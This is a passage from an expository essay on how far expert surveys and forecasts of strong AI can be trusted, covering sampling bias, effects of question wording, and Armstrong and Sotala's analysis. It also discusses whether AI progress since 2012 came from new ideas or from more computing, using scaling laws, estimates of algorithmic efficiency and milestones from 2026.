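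The dates don't show whether respondents thought strong AI needed more engineering or a missing idea. One might write 2040 because the known methods seemed to need about thirty years of work, and another because thirty years seemed long enough for somebody to find the idea. Müller and Bostrom found no relevant correlations between the approaches people chose and the dates they gave, so respondents who hoped for unknown methods apparently didn't expect to wait much longer than the others. This fits McCarthy's point that a missing idea makes the date of strong AI unpredictable rather than distant. But if those respondents had fully followed his reasoning, they should also have left more years between their 10% and 90% dates than the others did. Müller and Bostrom didn't report whether this was so, but they put the raw answers online, where anyone could check.

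## How much weight could those surveys bear?

Most of the surveys estimated a 50% chance of strong AI by some date between 2035 and 2050. Their agreement is limited evidence because several of them drew on largely the same group of people, and small changes in wording could move the answers by decades. Some critics doubted that anyone, even an expert, could make such a forecast.

### Whom the surveys reached

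People who expect strong AI soon have more reason to work on it. Suppose 1,000 students know equally much about AI, and half expect strong AI in 2035 and half in 2085. If 10% of the first group and 1% of the second go into AGI research, the field gains 50 people who expect it in 2035 and 5 who expect it in 2085. A survey of these 55 would show near-unanimity for 2035, even though they know no more about AI than the students who didn't join the field.

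AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* shows a gap of this kind in public statements made since 2000. AGI researchers thought human-level AI would be more likely than not from a median year of 2033, compared with 2051 for other AI researchers, 2031 for futurists and 2101 for everybody else. But these groups are tiny. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* counts 13 AGI researchers, 16 other AI researchers, six futurists and only six others, whose median was 2101.

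The gap in Müller and Bostrom's survey was smaller, about a decade. Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, also found a gap when they surveyed people at three conferences in the summer of 2018. People at the Prague meeting on human-level AI, which included that year's AGI conference, gave earlier dates, and with more confidence, than people at two mainstream conferences in Stockholm.

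AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* treats the gap between different groups' predicted dates as a rough upper limit on the bias. That gap is about two decades between AGI researchers and other AI researchers, and several more between AI researchers and outsiders. But AGI researchers may give earlier dates because they know more about the problem, and the figures can't separate the effect of knowledge from that of enthusiasm.

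Outsiders are not always more cautious, either. In a 2017 survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, the median 50% dates of AI and robotics researchers were in the 2060s, while that of the 548 non-experts was 2039. The non-experts had been reading an online article about a poker program. People who read such articles are hardly typical of the public, so this sample probably had a selection bias of its own.

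The surveys had one advantage over public statements. Someone with a startling date has more reason to announce it than someone who expects little this century, but surveys collect answers from both. When AI Impacts compared seven surveys with statements by similar people, about half of the surveys gave dates roughly a decade later, and the others gave similar dates.

### Small samples and low response rates

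The foundation Open Philanthropy found at least one of three faults in most of the early surveys: the participants were mostly not AI scientists, they were mainly enthusiasts for human-level AI, or the organisers had no objective rule for choosing them. It thought only Müller and Bostrom's survey of the hundred most cited AI authors avoided all three. MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, also complained of "rather strong sampling bias", although its own members had good reason to welcome early dates.

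Even in the survey of the hundred most cited authors, only 29 answered, so the other 71 could have moved the median of the whole hundred almost anywhere. People interested in the subject also seem to have been more likely to reply. About 65% of the AGI group returned the questionnaire, but only about 10% of the Greek AI association did.

Later surveys had far more answers but no better response rates. AI Impacts reports response rates of 21% in 2016, 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023 for its surveys of authors at leading conferences. The organisers of the 2023 survey checked for bias and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates. This makes bias from differences between those groups less likely, but it doesn't show whether people with short timelines were keener to reply within each group.

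Some of the refusals were certainly not random. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer because he thought many were written from the viewpoint of people who fear that AI will destroy humanity. Dreyfus had refused Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire for a similar reason. If sceptics often refuse, the published dates will be earlier than those expected by experts as a whole.

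### What a change of wording could do

Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked when AI systems would collectively be able to do 90% of the tasks that people are paid for. The median date for a 50% chance was 25 years ahead, and for 99% of the tasks it was 50 years. Going from 90% to 99% therefore accounted for half of the predicted wait, so a survey question about "most human professions" concerns a very different machine from a question about all of them.

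AI Impacts got a stranger result in its 2016 survey. It asked some researchers when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and their median answer for a 50% chance was 45 years. It asked others the same question about every occupation, and their median answer was about 120 years. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first.

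The contradiction persisted in 2023, when the two dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. The LessWrong post *high level machine intelligence and full automation of labor* notes that most people who report these surveys mention only the earlier date, and that combining the two can give a single date of 2073. It considers several explanations for the contradiction and finds none fully satisfying. Perhaps "task" makes people think of the things researchers test programs on, while "occupation" makes them think of surgeons and plumbers. The 69-year gap between the dates for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement is much larger than the gap between the dates given by AGI researchers and their colleagues.

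### Armstrong and Sotala's collection of forecasts

In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) asked whether experts had any skill at this kind of forecast. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter, working for the Singularity Institute, had searched the literature from 1950 onwards and collected 257 predictions about AI, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, and if someone gave a date by which they thought AI was 50% likely, he used that. If a source summarised several experts, he used the median prediction. When someone had dated only partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unadjusted.

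The experts' dates were often fifty years apart, but 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) placed strong AI between 16 and 25 years after the prediction, as did 13 of the 33 non-expert ones (39%). A cynical explanation is that forecasters choose dates soon enough to make their work sound important but late enough to avoid embarrassment. Armstrong and Sotala called the cluster weak evidence for this. They rejected another cynical theory, that experts expect AI just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's lifespan, only 12 placed AI within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

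They were more troubled that the experts' predictions, the non-experts' predictions and 15 predictions that had already failed all showed much the same pattern. The comparison with the failures is weaker than it looks, though, because only predictions with short horizons could have failed by 2012. A 1970 prediction that AI would arrive in 2040, for example, could not have.

The comparison with non-experts was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the dataset had no column for expertise, only one for how people had arrived at their predicted dates. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have read the entry "expert authority" in that column to mean that the person was an expert. Kurzweil and Moravec were therefore counted as experts in some rows and non-experts in others, while Goertzel and Hutter were counted as non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala accepted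 the correction, and MIRI's *Revisions* records that the institute added a warning to the paper in October 2017.

Armstrong recounted the predictions with people sorted by what they did:

| Group | Predicted AI in 10–25 years | Predicted AI in over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

He warned that the data were extremely sparse. Still, the groups clearly differ, so the claim that experts were indistinguishable from everyone else does not hold. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away still appears in every group but the last.

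AI Impacts also cleaned up the collection. It removed duplicates, summaries of surveys and repeated predictions by the same person within ten years, and added a few that Wang and Potter had missed, which left 65. The median of Armstrong's dates stayed at 2030. The cleaned data confirm that a forecaster's age has almost nothing to do with the forecast. They also suggest that the earliest forecasters really were unusually hopeful, since all six predictions from before 1980 were for less than 30 years ahead, the median for the whole set. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, this would happen with a probability of

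0.5⁶ ≈ 1.6%

The more lasting part of Armstrong and Sotala's paper draws on psychological research into when experts perform well, and doesn't depend on the dataset. Experts do best at tasks that come up repeatedly, that they can break into parts, and above all that quickly show them whether they were right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, but someone who predicted in 2012 that AI would arrive in 2040 had never seen such a machine and would not learn the outcome for decades.

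Armstrong and Sotala also distinguished "grind", meaning hard work and money, from insight. People predict grind fairly well. Video game makers, for example, can announce release dates even though designing a game takes a good deal of creativity. Insight is harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom say when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that a forecast based on grind deserves trust only if the forecaster shows that no new insight is needed, and they thought the case for whole brain emulation was one of the few that did so convincingly.

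The surveys are a poor way to decide between the engineering view and the missing-theory view, because we would have to settle that dispute before we knew how far to trust the experts' dates. Experts might be able to estimate the remaining work if the engineering view is correct, but if it is wrong, their dates are guesses about when somebody will have an idea.

### A panel that deliberated

People may answer a questionnaire with opinions they formed in a minute. The AAAI tried a slower method in 2008, when its president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, set up a panel on the long-term future of AI. About two dozen leading researchers took part, including Dietterich, Andrew Ng and Margaret Boden. They discussed the subject by email and phone for several months, then met at Asilomar in California in February 2009. The location recalled a 1975 meeting there about the risks of genetic engineering.

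Horvitz and Selman (2009), in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, reported overall scepticism about a coming "singularity" and about an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design ever more intelligent computers. One subgroup recommended telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely. The panel expected great benefits from AI in medicine, transport and science. Horvitz and Selman also observed that AI scientists openly called the pace of progress somewhat disappointing.

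Deliberation lets people hear one another's reasons, which no questionnaire in those years did. But the interim report gives no date for strong AI, no probabilities and no count of who disagreed, so nobody can score its accuracy. The panel also addressed a more extreme claim than the surveys did. A member could have expected machines to do most human jobs by 2050 and still doubted that they would then improve themselves explosively.

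The panel's mood did not last long either. Bart Selman, its other chair, wrote in the slides of a later talk, *Intelligence Explosion*, that many AI researchers had changed their minds within five years, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. The panel was a careful discussion among well-chosen experts and gave a fair picture of their views in 2009, but it gave little warning of how those views would change by 2014.

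### Hanson's extrapolation

Robin Hanson's informal poll asked only about the past 20 years, so it didn't rely on predictions. It grew out of a conference on uncertainty in AI in August 2012, where he estimated that this field had come 5% to 10% of the way to human level. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson says he then put the same question to researchers he met elsewhere. He asked them to judge each field as people had defined it 20 years before, so that they wouldn't pick out whatever had since gone well.

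If a field has covered a fraction f of the distance in 20 years and continues at the same pace, the time remaining is

20 / f − 20 years

Melanie Mitchell estimated that reasoning by analogy had come 5% of the way to human level in 20 years. At that rate the whole distance would take 400 years, which leaves 380. Murray Shanahan's 10% for knowledge representation leaves 180 years, and Claire Cardie's 20% for language processing leaves 80. Aaron Dollar thought robots had come less than 1% of the way to human skill at grasping things, which leaves more than 1,980 years. Boi Faltings said that programs in his field, constraint solving, had been past human level for 20 years. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* used the median of all the answers to arrive at the year 2392.

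It also reports that AI Impacts put similar questions to machine learning researchers in 2016. The median extrapolation from their answers was 2056, more than three centuries earlier than in Hanson's survey. Experience explains part of the difference, since Hanson asked only people with at least 20 years in their field. In the 2016 survey, the answers of the eight people with that much experience implied 2162, while the answers of those with less than ten years implied 2044. Two thirds of the 2016 respondents thought progress was accelerating, which would lower the average rate seen by people who had also worked through the slower early years.

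Straight-line extrapolation is the weakest part of Hanson's method. Suppose that the distance covered doubles every ten years. A field that has come 5% of the way needs about 4.3 more doublings to reach 100%, or 43 years, where Hanson's formula gives 380. There is good reason to expect something closer to doubling, because the computing power available to researchers was itself growing exponentially. If it had grown a thousandfold in the 20 years that people were describing, then another 372 years at that rate would multiply it by

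1,000^(372/20) ≈ 10⁵⁶

It is hard to believe that AI would need anything like this much.

Later progress in Cardie's field is a rough test of her estimate. Her answer implied human-level language processing in about 2093, but by the mid-2020s language models could do most of what her colleagues had been working on in 1993, including translation, summarisation and question answering.

### Etzioni's counter-survey

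Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle and had been a member of the AAAI panel, suspected that Müller and Bostrom had asked the wrong people. In March 2016 the AAAI sent a question on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had elected for lasting contributions to the field. As he explained in MIT Technology Review (2016), he asked when they thought we would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. Eighty of them replied. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the results, which come to these numbers of people:

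| Answer | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% | 0 |
| In the next 10–25 years | 7.5% | 6 |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 54 |
| Never | 25% | 20 |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future and concluded that the experts did not see superintelligence as a threat. His sample was better than most, but his conclusion doesn't follow. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years", and he was very worried. They wrote that Etzioni's headline could as easily have been that 75% of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

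The fellows' answers didn't contradict the survey that Etzioni was criticising. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had put the 50% date for human-level machines at 2040 and expected superintelligence within 30 years after that, so most of them should also have ticked "more than 25 years", which in 2016 meant after 2041. Dafoe and Russell compared the two sets of results in detail and found them similar, according to FHI, the Oxford institute where Bostrom worked. Etzioni apologised and published a constructive response. The one real difference is that a quarter of the fellows said "never", a much larger share than in Müller and Bostrom's survey, though the fellows were asked about a more demanding machine.

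### What can be scored by 2026

In the oldest survey of this kind, the British AI researcher Donald Michie asked 67 computer scientists in 1972 when a computer would show intelligence at the level of an adult human. According to AI Impacts, somewhat less than a third said 1992, almost another third said 2022, and the rest said later. The median answer was 50 years, or 2022, which proved too early. But it was more cautious than the about 28 years that Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave in 2012, which counts against the common belief that all early forecasts were wildly optimistic.

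Of the surveys around 2010, the one from the AGI-09 conference is the easiest to check, because respondents gave dates for separate milestones. Their median dates for passing the Turing test were 2020 for a 10% chance and 2040 for a 50% chance. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen of the University of California, San Diego, published controlled tests in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. Each judge exchanged messages with a person and a program at the same time for five minutes, then picked which was the person. Judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had been instructed to adopt a human persona, 73% of the time, and ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

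A straight line between the AGI-09 medians gives about a 20% chance that a machine would pass the Turing test by 2025. A machine did pass earlier than the typical respondent expected, but a one-in-five event is not very surprising. Jones and Bergen's test also lasted only five minutes, while at least some of the AGI-09 respondents had an hour-long test in mind, so the result can't show how a model would do against a skilled interrogator for an hour.

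The AGI-09 respondents also gave AI a 50% chance of matching a third-grade pupil by 2030, but language models could already answer written test questions for nine-year-olds by about 2023. This supports the respondent who had expected AI to pass the school test first.

Müller and Bostrom's 10% date of 2022 has passed too, without a machine that could do most human professions. This hardly counts against the respondents, who thought it 90% likely. Someone who had given a 10% chance by 2022 and 50% by 2040 should now put the chance of arrival by 2040 at

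(0.5 − 0.1) / (1 − 0.1) ≈ 44%

The 50% date of 2040 is still 14 years away, and we will learn little when it arrives, because an even chance is compatible with either outcome. We can judge such forecasts only in groups, by checking whether about half of the events have happened by their 50% dates. AI Impacts' 2016 survey allows this, since it asked about 32 smaller milestones, such as folding laundry and writing school essays. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked them in 2023 and judged that, overall, the experts had got the pace "just right". That is the best evidence that AI researchers can forecast their field, though it covers only seven years.

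### How the dates have moved

Later surveys mostly asked about more capable machines than Müller and Bostrom did. The table shows the median 50% dates from AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2026, Gruetzemacher and colleagues' survey of 2018, and a 2019 survey reported in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022).

| Year | Answers | What machines must do | 50% date | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
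| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 45 |
| 2018 | 164 | 99% of paid tasks, with one broadly capable system | 2074 | 56 |
| 2019 | 296 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2059 | 40 |
| 2022 | 461 | As in 2016 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 1,714 | As in 2016 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | – | Human-level machine intelligence | 2042 | 16 |

The later dates given in the surveys from 2016 to 2022 don't show that researchers had become more pessimistic since 2013, because the milestone had become much harder. The 2013 survey asked when machines would do most professions as well as a typical person, while the later ones asked when they would do every task more cheaply than people. ChatGPT came out between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and the median moved 13 years closer, which suggests that the 2022 respondents hadn't foreseen such systems. The 2026 figure, which AI Impacts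 published in September, also falls inside the window of 16 to 25 years that made Armstrong and Sotala suspicious, although this time the respondents had some impressive machines as evidence.

An alternative is to ask people with a proven record of forecasting other things. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* describes a 2022 survey of 33 "superforecasters", people who had done exceptionally well at predicting political events. Their median estimate was a 25% chance of AGI by 2048. But they knew little about AI, and their predictions about how fast the computing used for training would grow soon proved wrong.

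In June 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute published the answers of both kinds of people in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. It defined AGI as a system better than a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that this happens, their median year was 2050, and the superforecasters' was 2047. Without the assumption, the experts' figures imply a chance by 2050 of only about

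0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

so their true 50% date is some years later than 2050. AI Impacts' definition, at least in its earlier surveys, took in physical work as well, which ought to have made its date the later of the two.

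## Did progress after 2010 come from new ideas or from more computing and effort?

Researchers predicted earlier dates for strong AI after ChatGPT appeared, but the surveys didn't cover what had made such systems possible. The explanation is a better test of the engineering and missing-theory views than any forecast, though it depends on what counts as a new idea.

A new idea can be a technique, an empirical regularity or a theory. A technique is a way of building or training a system. An empirical regularity is a measured pattern that people can use for prediction without being able to explain it, as sailors used tide tables long before Newton explained the tides. A theory, such as Newton's, explains why something works. Yudkowsky and Deutsch thought strong AI needed a theory. McCarthy asked more loosely for new fundamental ideas, so a sufficiently original technique might have satisfied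 him.

### Four steps between 2012 and 2024

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network, now called AlexNet, in the ImageNet competition, where programs had to name the main object in a photograph. Each program had five guesses per photograph. AlexNet missed on 15.3% of the photographs, compared with 26.2% for the next best team's program. AlexNet applied the same small detectors at every position in the image, so it didn't have to learn to recognize an edge separately in each part of the image.

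AlexNet is the clearest case for the engineering view. Its design dated from around 1980, and the training method had become popular in 1986. The team added some useful techniques, such as randomly switching off units during training so that the network wouldn't depend too much on any one of them. But they could train it mainly because they had 1.2 million labelled photographs and two graphics processors. With 60 million weights, it was five times the size of the network that Cireşan and colleagues had used to read digits two years earlier.

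The transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017, was a more original technique. The leading language networks of the time, LSTMs, read a text one word at a time and carried forward a running summary. A transformer instead processes each word using the other words directly, and calculates how much weight to give each of them. For example, it can give "trophy" a large weight when processing the word "it" in Levesque's sentence about the trophy and the suitcase. During training it also handles all the words at once, which suits graphics processors. Earlier networks had used such weights since 2014, but still read text one word at a time. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation and did not present it as a theory of thought.

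In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws, which are an empirical regularity. They measured how a language model's error in predicting text falls as its developers use more computing, data and weights. (Researchers at Baidu had reported similar patterns in 2017.) For computing C, the law has roughly the form

avoidable error = a × C^−b

where a and b are constants that researchers fit to their measurements. Text is partly unpredictable, so some error always remains, and the law describes the rest. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured b at 0.093 for small transformers. Ten times as much computing therefore multiplies the avoidable error by

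10^−0.093 ≈ 0.81

which is a reduction of about 19%. A company could train a few cheap models, extend the line, and estimate the error of a model that would cost a thousand times as much. The law did not make any model better by itself, but it gave companies a reason to pay for large ones.

Kaplan and colleagues mistakenly advised using most of any extra computing for bigger networks and relatively little for more text. In 2022 a group at DeepMind found that both should grow in the same proportion. Training takes about six operations per weight for each piece of text, so with a hundred times as much computing, a network should have ten times the weights and train on ten times the text. A theory of why these networks learn might have exposed the error at once, but researchers had none and had to find it by training more models.

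Reinforcement learning for reasoning became prominent in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, a model that writes out a long series of steps before it answers. Training gives such a model problems whose answers a program can check, such as sums or computer code, and makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Learning from reward is decades old, and AlphaGo used it, but applying it to the written reasoning of a large language model was new.

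Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change to reasoning models was worth a tenfold increase in the computing used for initial training on text, though each answer costs more to produce. The analyst firm SemiAnalysis reports in *RL environments and RL for science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and GPT-5 on the same base model, GPT-4o. By its account, 18 months of improvement came from later training, much of it from using more computing for reinforcement learning. This was also scaling, but a new technique had first made the extra computing useful.

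None of the four steps supplied a theory of intelligence. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody could get far without one, but weaker evidence against Deutsch's view, because he could reply that none of these systems is an AGI.

### Dividing the credit

Several groups have tried to measure how much of the progress came from better methods, usually by comparing how much computing older and newer methods need to reach the same result. If a model from one year needs 100 units of computing to reach a certain score and a model from the next year needs 40, the newer method is 2.5 times as efficient.

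Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, fitted a statistical model to hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023. Their best estimate was that the computing needed for a given result halved every 8.4 months, which gives a yearly saving of

2^(12/8.4) ≈ 2.7

Over ten years, this compounds to a roughly 20,000-fold saving. The 95% interval for the estimate ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months, so the saving could be about 340-fold at the slow end or more than 100-million-fold at the fast end.

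Meanwhile, the computing used to train notable models grew by a factor of about 4.1 a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The two factors multiply, so effective computing grew about elevenfold a year. Since they multiply, we can divide the credit by comparing logarithms:

log 2.7 / (log 2.7 + log 4.1) ≈ 41%

Better methods contributed about 41% of the progress and more computing about 59%. The ends of the interval put the share from better methods between 29% and 57%.

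Cheaper hardware alone could not have produced the growth in computing. Even if a dollar bought twice as much computing every year, as Kurzweil believed, spending on AI models would still have had to double every year.

The range is so wide partly because new methods and bigger computers arrived together, which *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes as a common problem in this kind of research. If every newer model is also larger, it is hard to tell from the records which change improved it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of the usual assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold.

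Gundlach and colleagues therefore ran experiments in which they replaced individual components of a small modern transformer with older ones and measured how much more computing it needed to reach the same error. Most replacements changed the computing needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer itself, reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, far short of the factor of 22,000 that Ho and colleagues had estimated for 2012 to 2023.

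Most of this gap disappears if some improvements help more at a larger scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each further step in quality requires twelve times as much computing as the last with an LSTM, but only ten times as much with a transformer. The transformer's advantage then grows 1.2 times with each step, or about sixfold after ten steps. Gundlach and colleagues found a pattern of this kind. Their LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as their transformer to reach a high level of error, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. When they extrapolated to the computing typical of notable models in 2023, the advantage was 352 times. With the corrected scaling law and a few smaller improvements, the total reduction in computing since 2012 was 3,360-fold.

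| Estimate | Period | Total saving | Saving per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, image recognition | 2012–2019 | 44 times | 1.7 times |
| Ho and colleagues, language | 2012–2023 | 22,000 times | 2.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, language | 2012–2023 | 3,360 times | 2.1 times |
| Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, language | Early 2023 to late 2024 | 7.5 times | About 3.5 times |

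The experiments suggest roughly how long AI would have had to wait without the transformer. If computing grew 4.1 times a year, it would make up a factor of 352 in

log 352 / log 4.1 ≈ 4.2 years

This estimate is probably too short, because the LSTM's disadvantage keeps growing with scale, its word-by-word reading wastes much of a graphics processor's speed, and investors might not have paid for such poor results. The figure of 352 is also uncertain, because it extends a trend from networks with at most 29 million weights to models a few hundred times larger. Still, it makes McCarthy's "No" to bigger neural nets look too strong, since the old networks might have reached the same results some years later and at much greater expense.

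Computing and ideas were also less separate than people in the debate around 2010 assumed, because more computing helped researchers recognise good ideas as well as use them. An improvement that helps mainly at large scale looks modest in a small experiment, so a researcher who had thought of the transformer in 2010 might not have seen how valuable it was.

In the largest comparison of recent models, Mertens and colleagues attributed a bigger share of progress to computing. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with their scores on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and estimated how far each score depended on computing, release date and developer. Among the best models, they attributed 80% to 90% of performance to computing. Increased computing alone could account for the whole improvement from Meta's Llama 2 70B, the top model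 of their first period, to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the top model of their last.

That comparison probably exaggerates the role of scale. It uses an estimated difference in computing of nearly 5,000 times between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5, while growth of 4.1 times a year would give only about ten times over the same period. OpenAI has not published the computing used for GPT-4.5, and it had already released GPT-4, a much stronger model than Llama 2, by March 2023. If computing had grown tenfold while methods improved 7.5-fold, better methods would account for nearly half of the combined gain.

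Technique has mattered much more for smaller models. Among the major developers, the computing needed for a modest score on the same test fell by a factor of 50. Even within one company, some models used computing about 40 times as efficiently as others. Some of this efficiency comes from larger models, however, because developers often train small models on text that a larger one has written, and they don't count the larger model's computing in the small one's total.

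Better data may explain much of what these studies call algorithmic progress. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) compared improvements in models since GPT-2 in 2019 with improvements in their training text, and found that the data had contributed more, though they called it naive to conclude that work on the models had hardly mattered. GPT-2's text came from web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, developers started with scrapes of the whole internet and trained separate programs to select the passages that would help a model most. Selecting text well takes skill and many experiments, as building Watson did, but it is closer to the effort the engineering view called for than to a missing basic idea.

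### How far systems had come by late 2026

After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said he personally thought "we're there" on AGI. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. Both men know these systems well, but they also run companies that gain if customers agree. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test.

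One of Astra's most relevant results is on ARC-AGI-3, a test that puts a program into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. The program must explore, work out the goal and plan its actions. This resembles the Knoxville group's proposal to test systems on video games that the systems' developers had never seen. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard supporting software and 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between moves. On 96% of the levels, it needed fewer actions than the typical human tester. But the environments are small and artificial, and ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, cautions that even a perfect score wouldn't prove a system is an AGI.

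OpenAI also reported 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, but 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer programs and looks more like office work. These are the company's own figures.

The most striking result was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Armstrong and Sotala had used as an example of unpredictable insight. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, developed the proof with an internal version of the company's model Claude and released it on 20 November 2026. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that two groups certified it the next day using Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and the mathematician James Maynard said that no human yet fully understood it.

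A proof of this kind is very hard to dismiss as imitation. It also weakens the old assumption that more computing and effort can't produce insight. But Alpöge chose the approach and directed the work, which took about six weeks according to Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery*, so the case does not show what Claude would have done alone. The proof also came from a different company's model than the ARC-AGI-3 result. One system can't necessarily do everything that several systems can do between them, as the AGI Society had pointed out in September about a mathematical claim by OpenAI.

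Nilsson's criterion requires one kind of system that can do most of the jobs people are paid for, and none of these results shows that such a system exists. Tests of mathematics, games and computer use leave out nursing, plumbing and most other physical work, and they provide little evidence of whether a system can learn a new job over months as an employee does.

### Is an idea still missing?

The best-known recent evidence that researchers still doubt the engineering view is a survey by the AAAI, whose panel had been sceptical about radical predictions in 2009. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

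According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took part, of whom 67% worked mainly in academia, 19% worked in corporate research, and about a fifth were students. Participants could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, and only 31% chose robots and other AI with a body. The 76% may therefore be a share of far fewer than 475 people, and those who chose the AGI questions may have had stronger opinions than the rest.

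The question was about "current AI approaches" in general, but some reports narrowed this. For example, Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* stated that the respondents had doubted the scaling of large language models. The original, broader wording is also vaguer, so a respondent who expected AGI to need one more technique, such as reinforcement learning for reasoning, could have answered "unlikely" without believing that the field lacked a theory of intelligence. The survey therefore supports the view that something was missing, but not necessarily Yudkowsky's or Deutsch's version of the missing-theory view.

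The AAAI survey is also old by the standards of this field, since it came out in March 2025, only six months after o1. Over 60% of those who answered its questions on reasoning thought that a system with human-level reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, working largely with explicit rules and logic, as McCarthy's programs did. The mathematics of 2026 makes this look doubtful, since a neural network supplied much of the reasoning. But Lean, which checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, is a symbolic program, and nobody has said how to measure what fraction of such a combination is symbolic.

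Yann LeCun, a former chief AI scientist at Meta who helped develop the kind of network that won in 2012, has argued since at least 2022 that machines need to learn how the physical world behaves, and that predicting text is not enough. He disagreed when Elon Musk responded to the Riemann proof by declaring that superintelligence had arrived. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) quotes LeCun's post of 22 November, in which he wrote that no car could yet drive itself wherever a person can, although most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours and developers have billions of hours of data. He added that no robot came close to what an eight-year-old can do without training.

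One reader replied that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training. That is a fair correction, but it doesn't close the gap. At 16 waking hours a day, 17 years come to

17 × 365 × 16 ≈ 99,000 hours

and a billion hours is about 10,000 times as much. Another objected that driverless cars were already carrying passengers and drove better than people. Such services do exist, but they operate in chosen areas, while LeCun was asking for a car without that restriction. His comparison is good evidence that people learn physical skills from far less experience than machines do. It doesn't show that machines need a new theory to acquire the same skills, because they might get there with more data, as language models did.

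Dwarkesh Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, pointed out in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that AI companies were paying suppliers to build practice environments for separate skills, such as using a web browser or making financial models in Excel. He doubted that a system that learned like a person was close, arguing that such a system would pick up these skills on the job and make most of this work pointless. The practice environments resemble Cyc's hand-entered facts, though a model that practises one skill can also improve at related ones.

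Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 nine months later is a partial answer to Patel, since the model worked out unfamiliar environments without specific instructions. But it only had to retain what it learned about each one for the length of a game, while Patel was asking for a system that keeps what it learns and builds on it.

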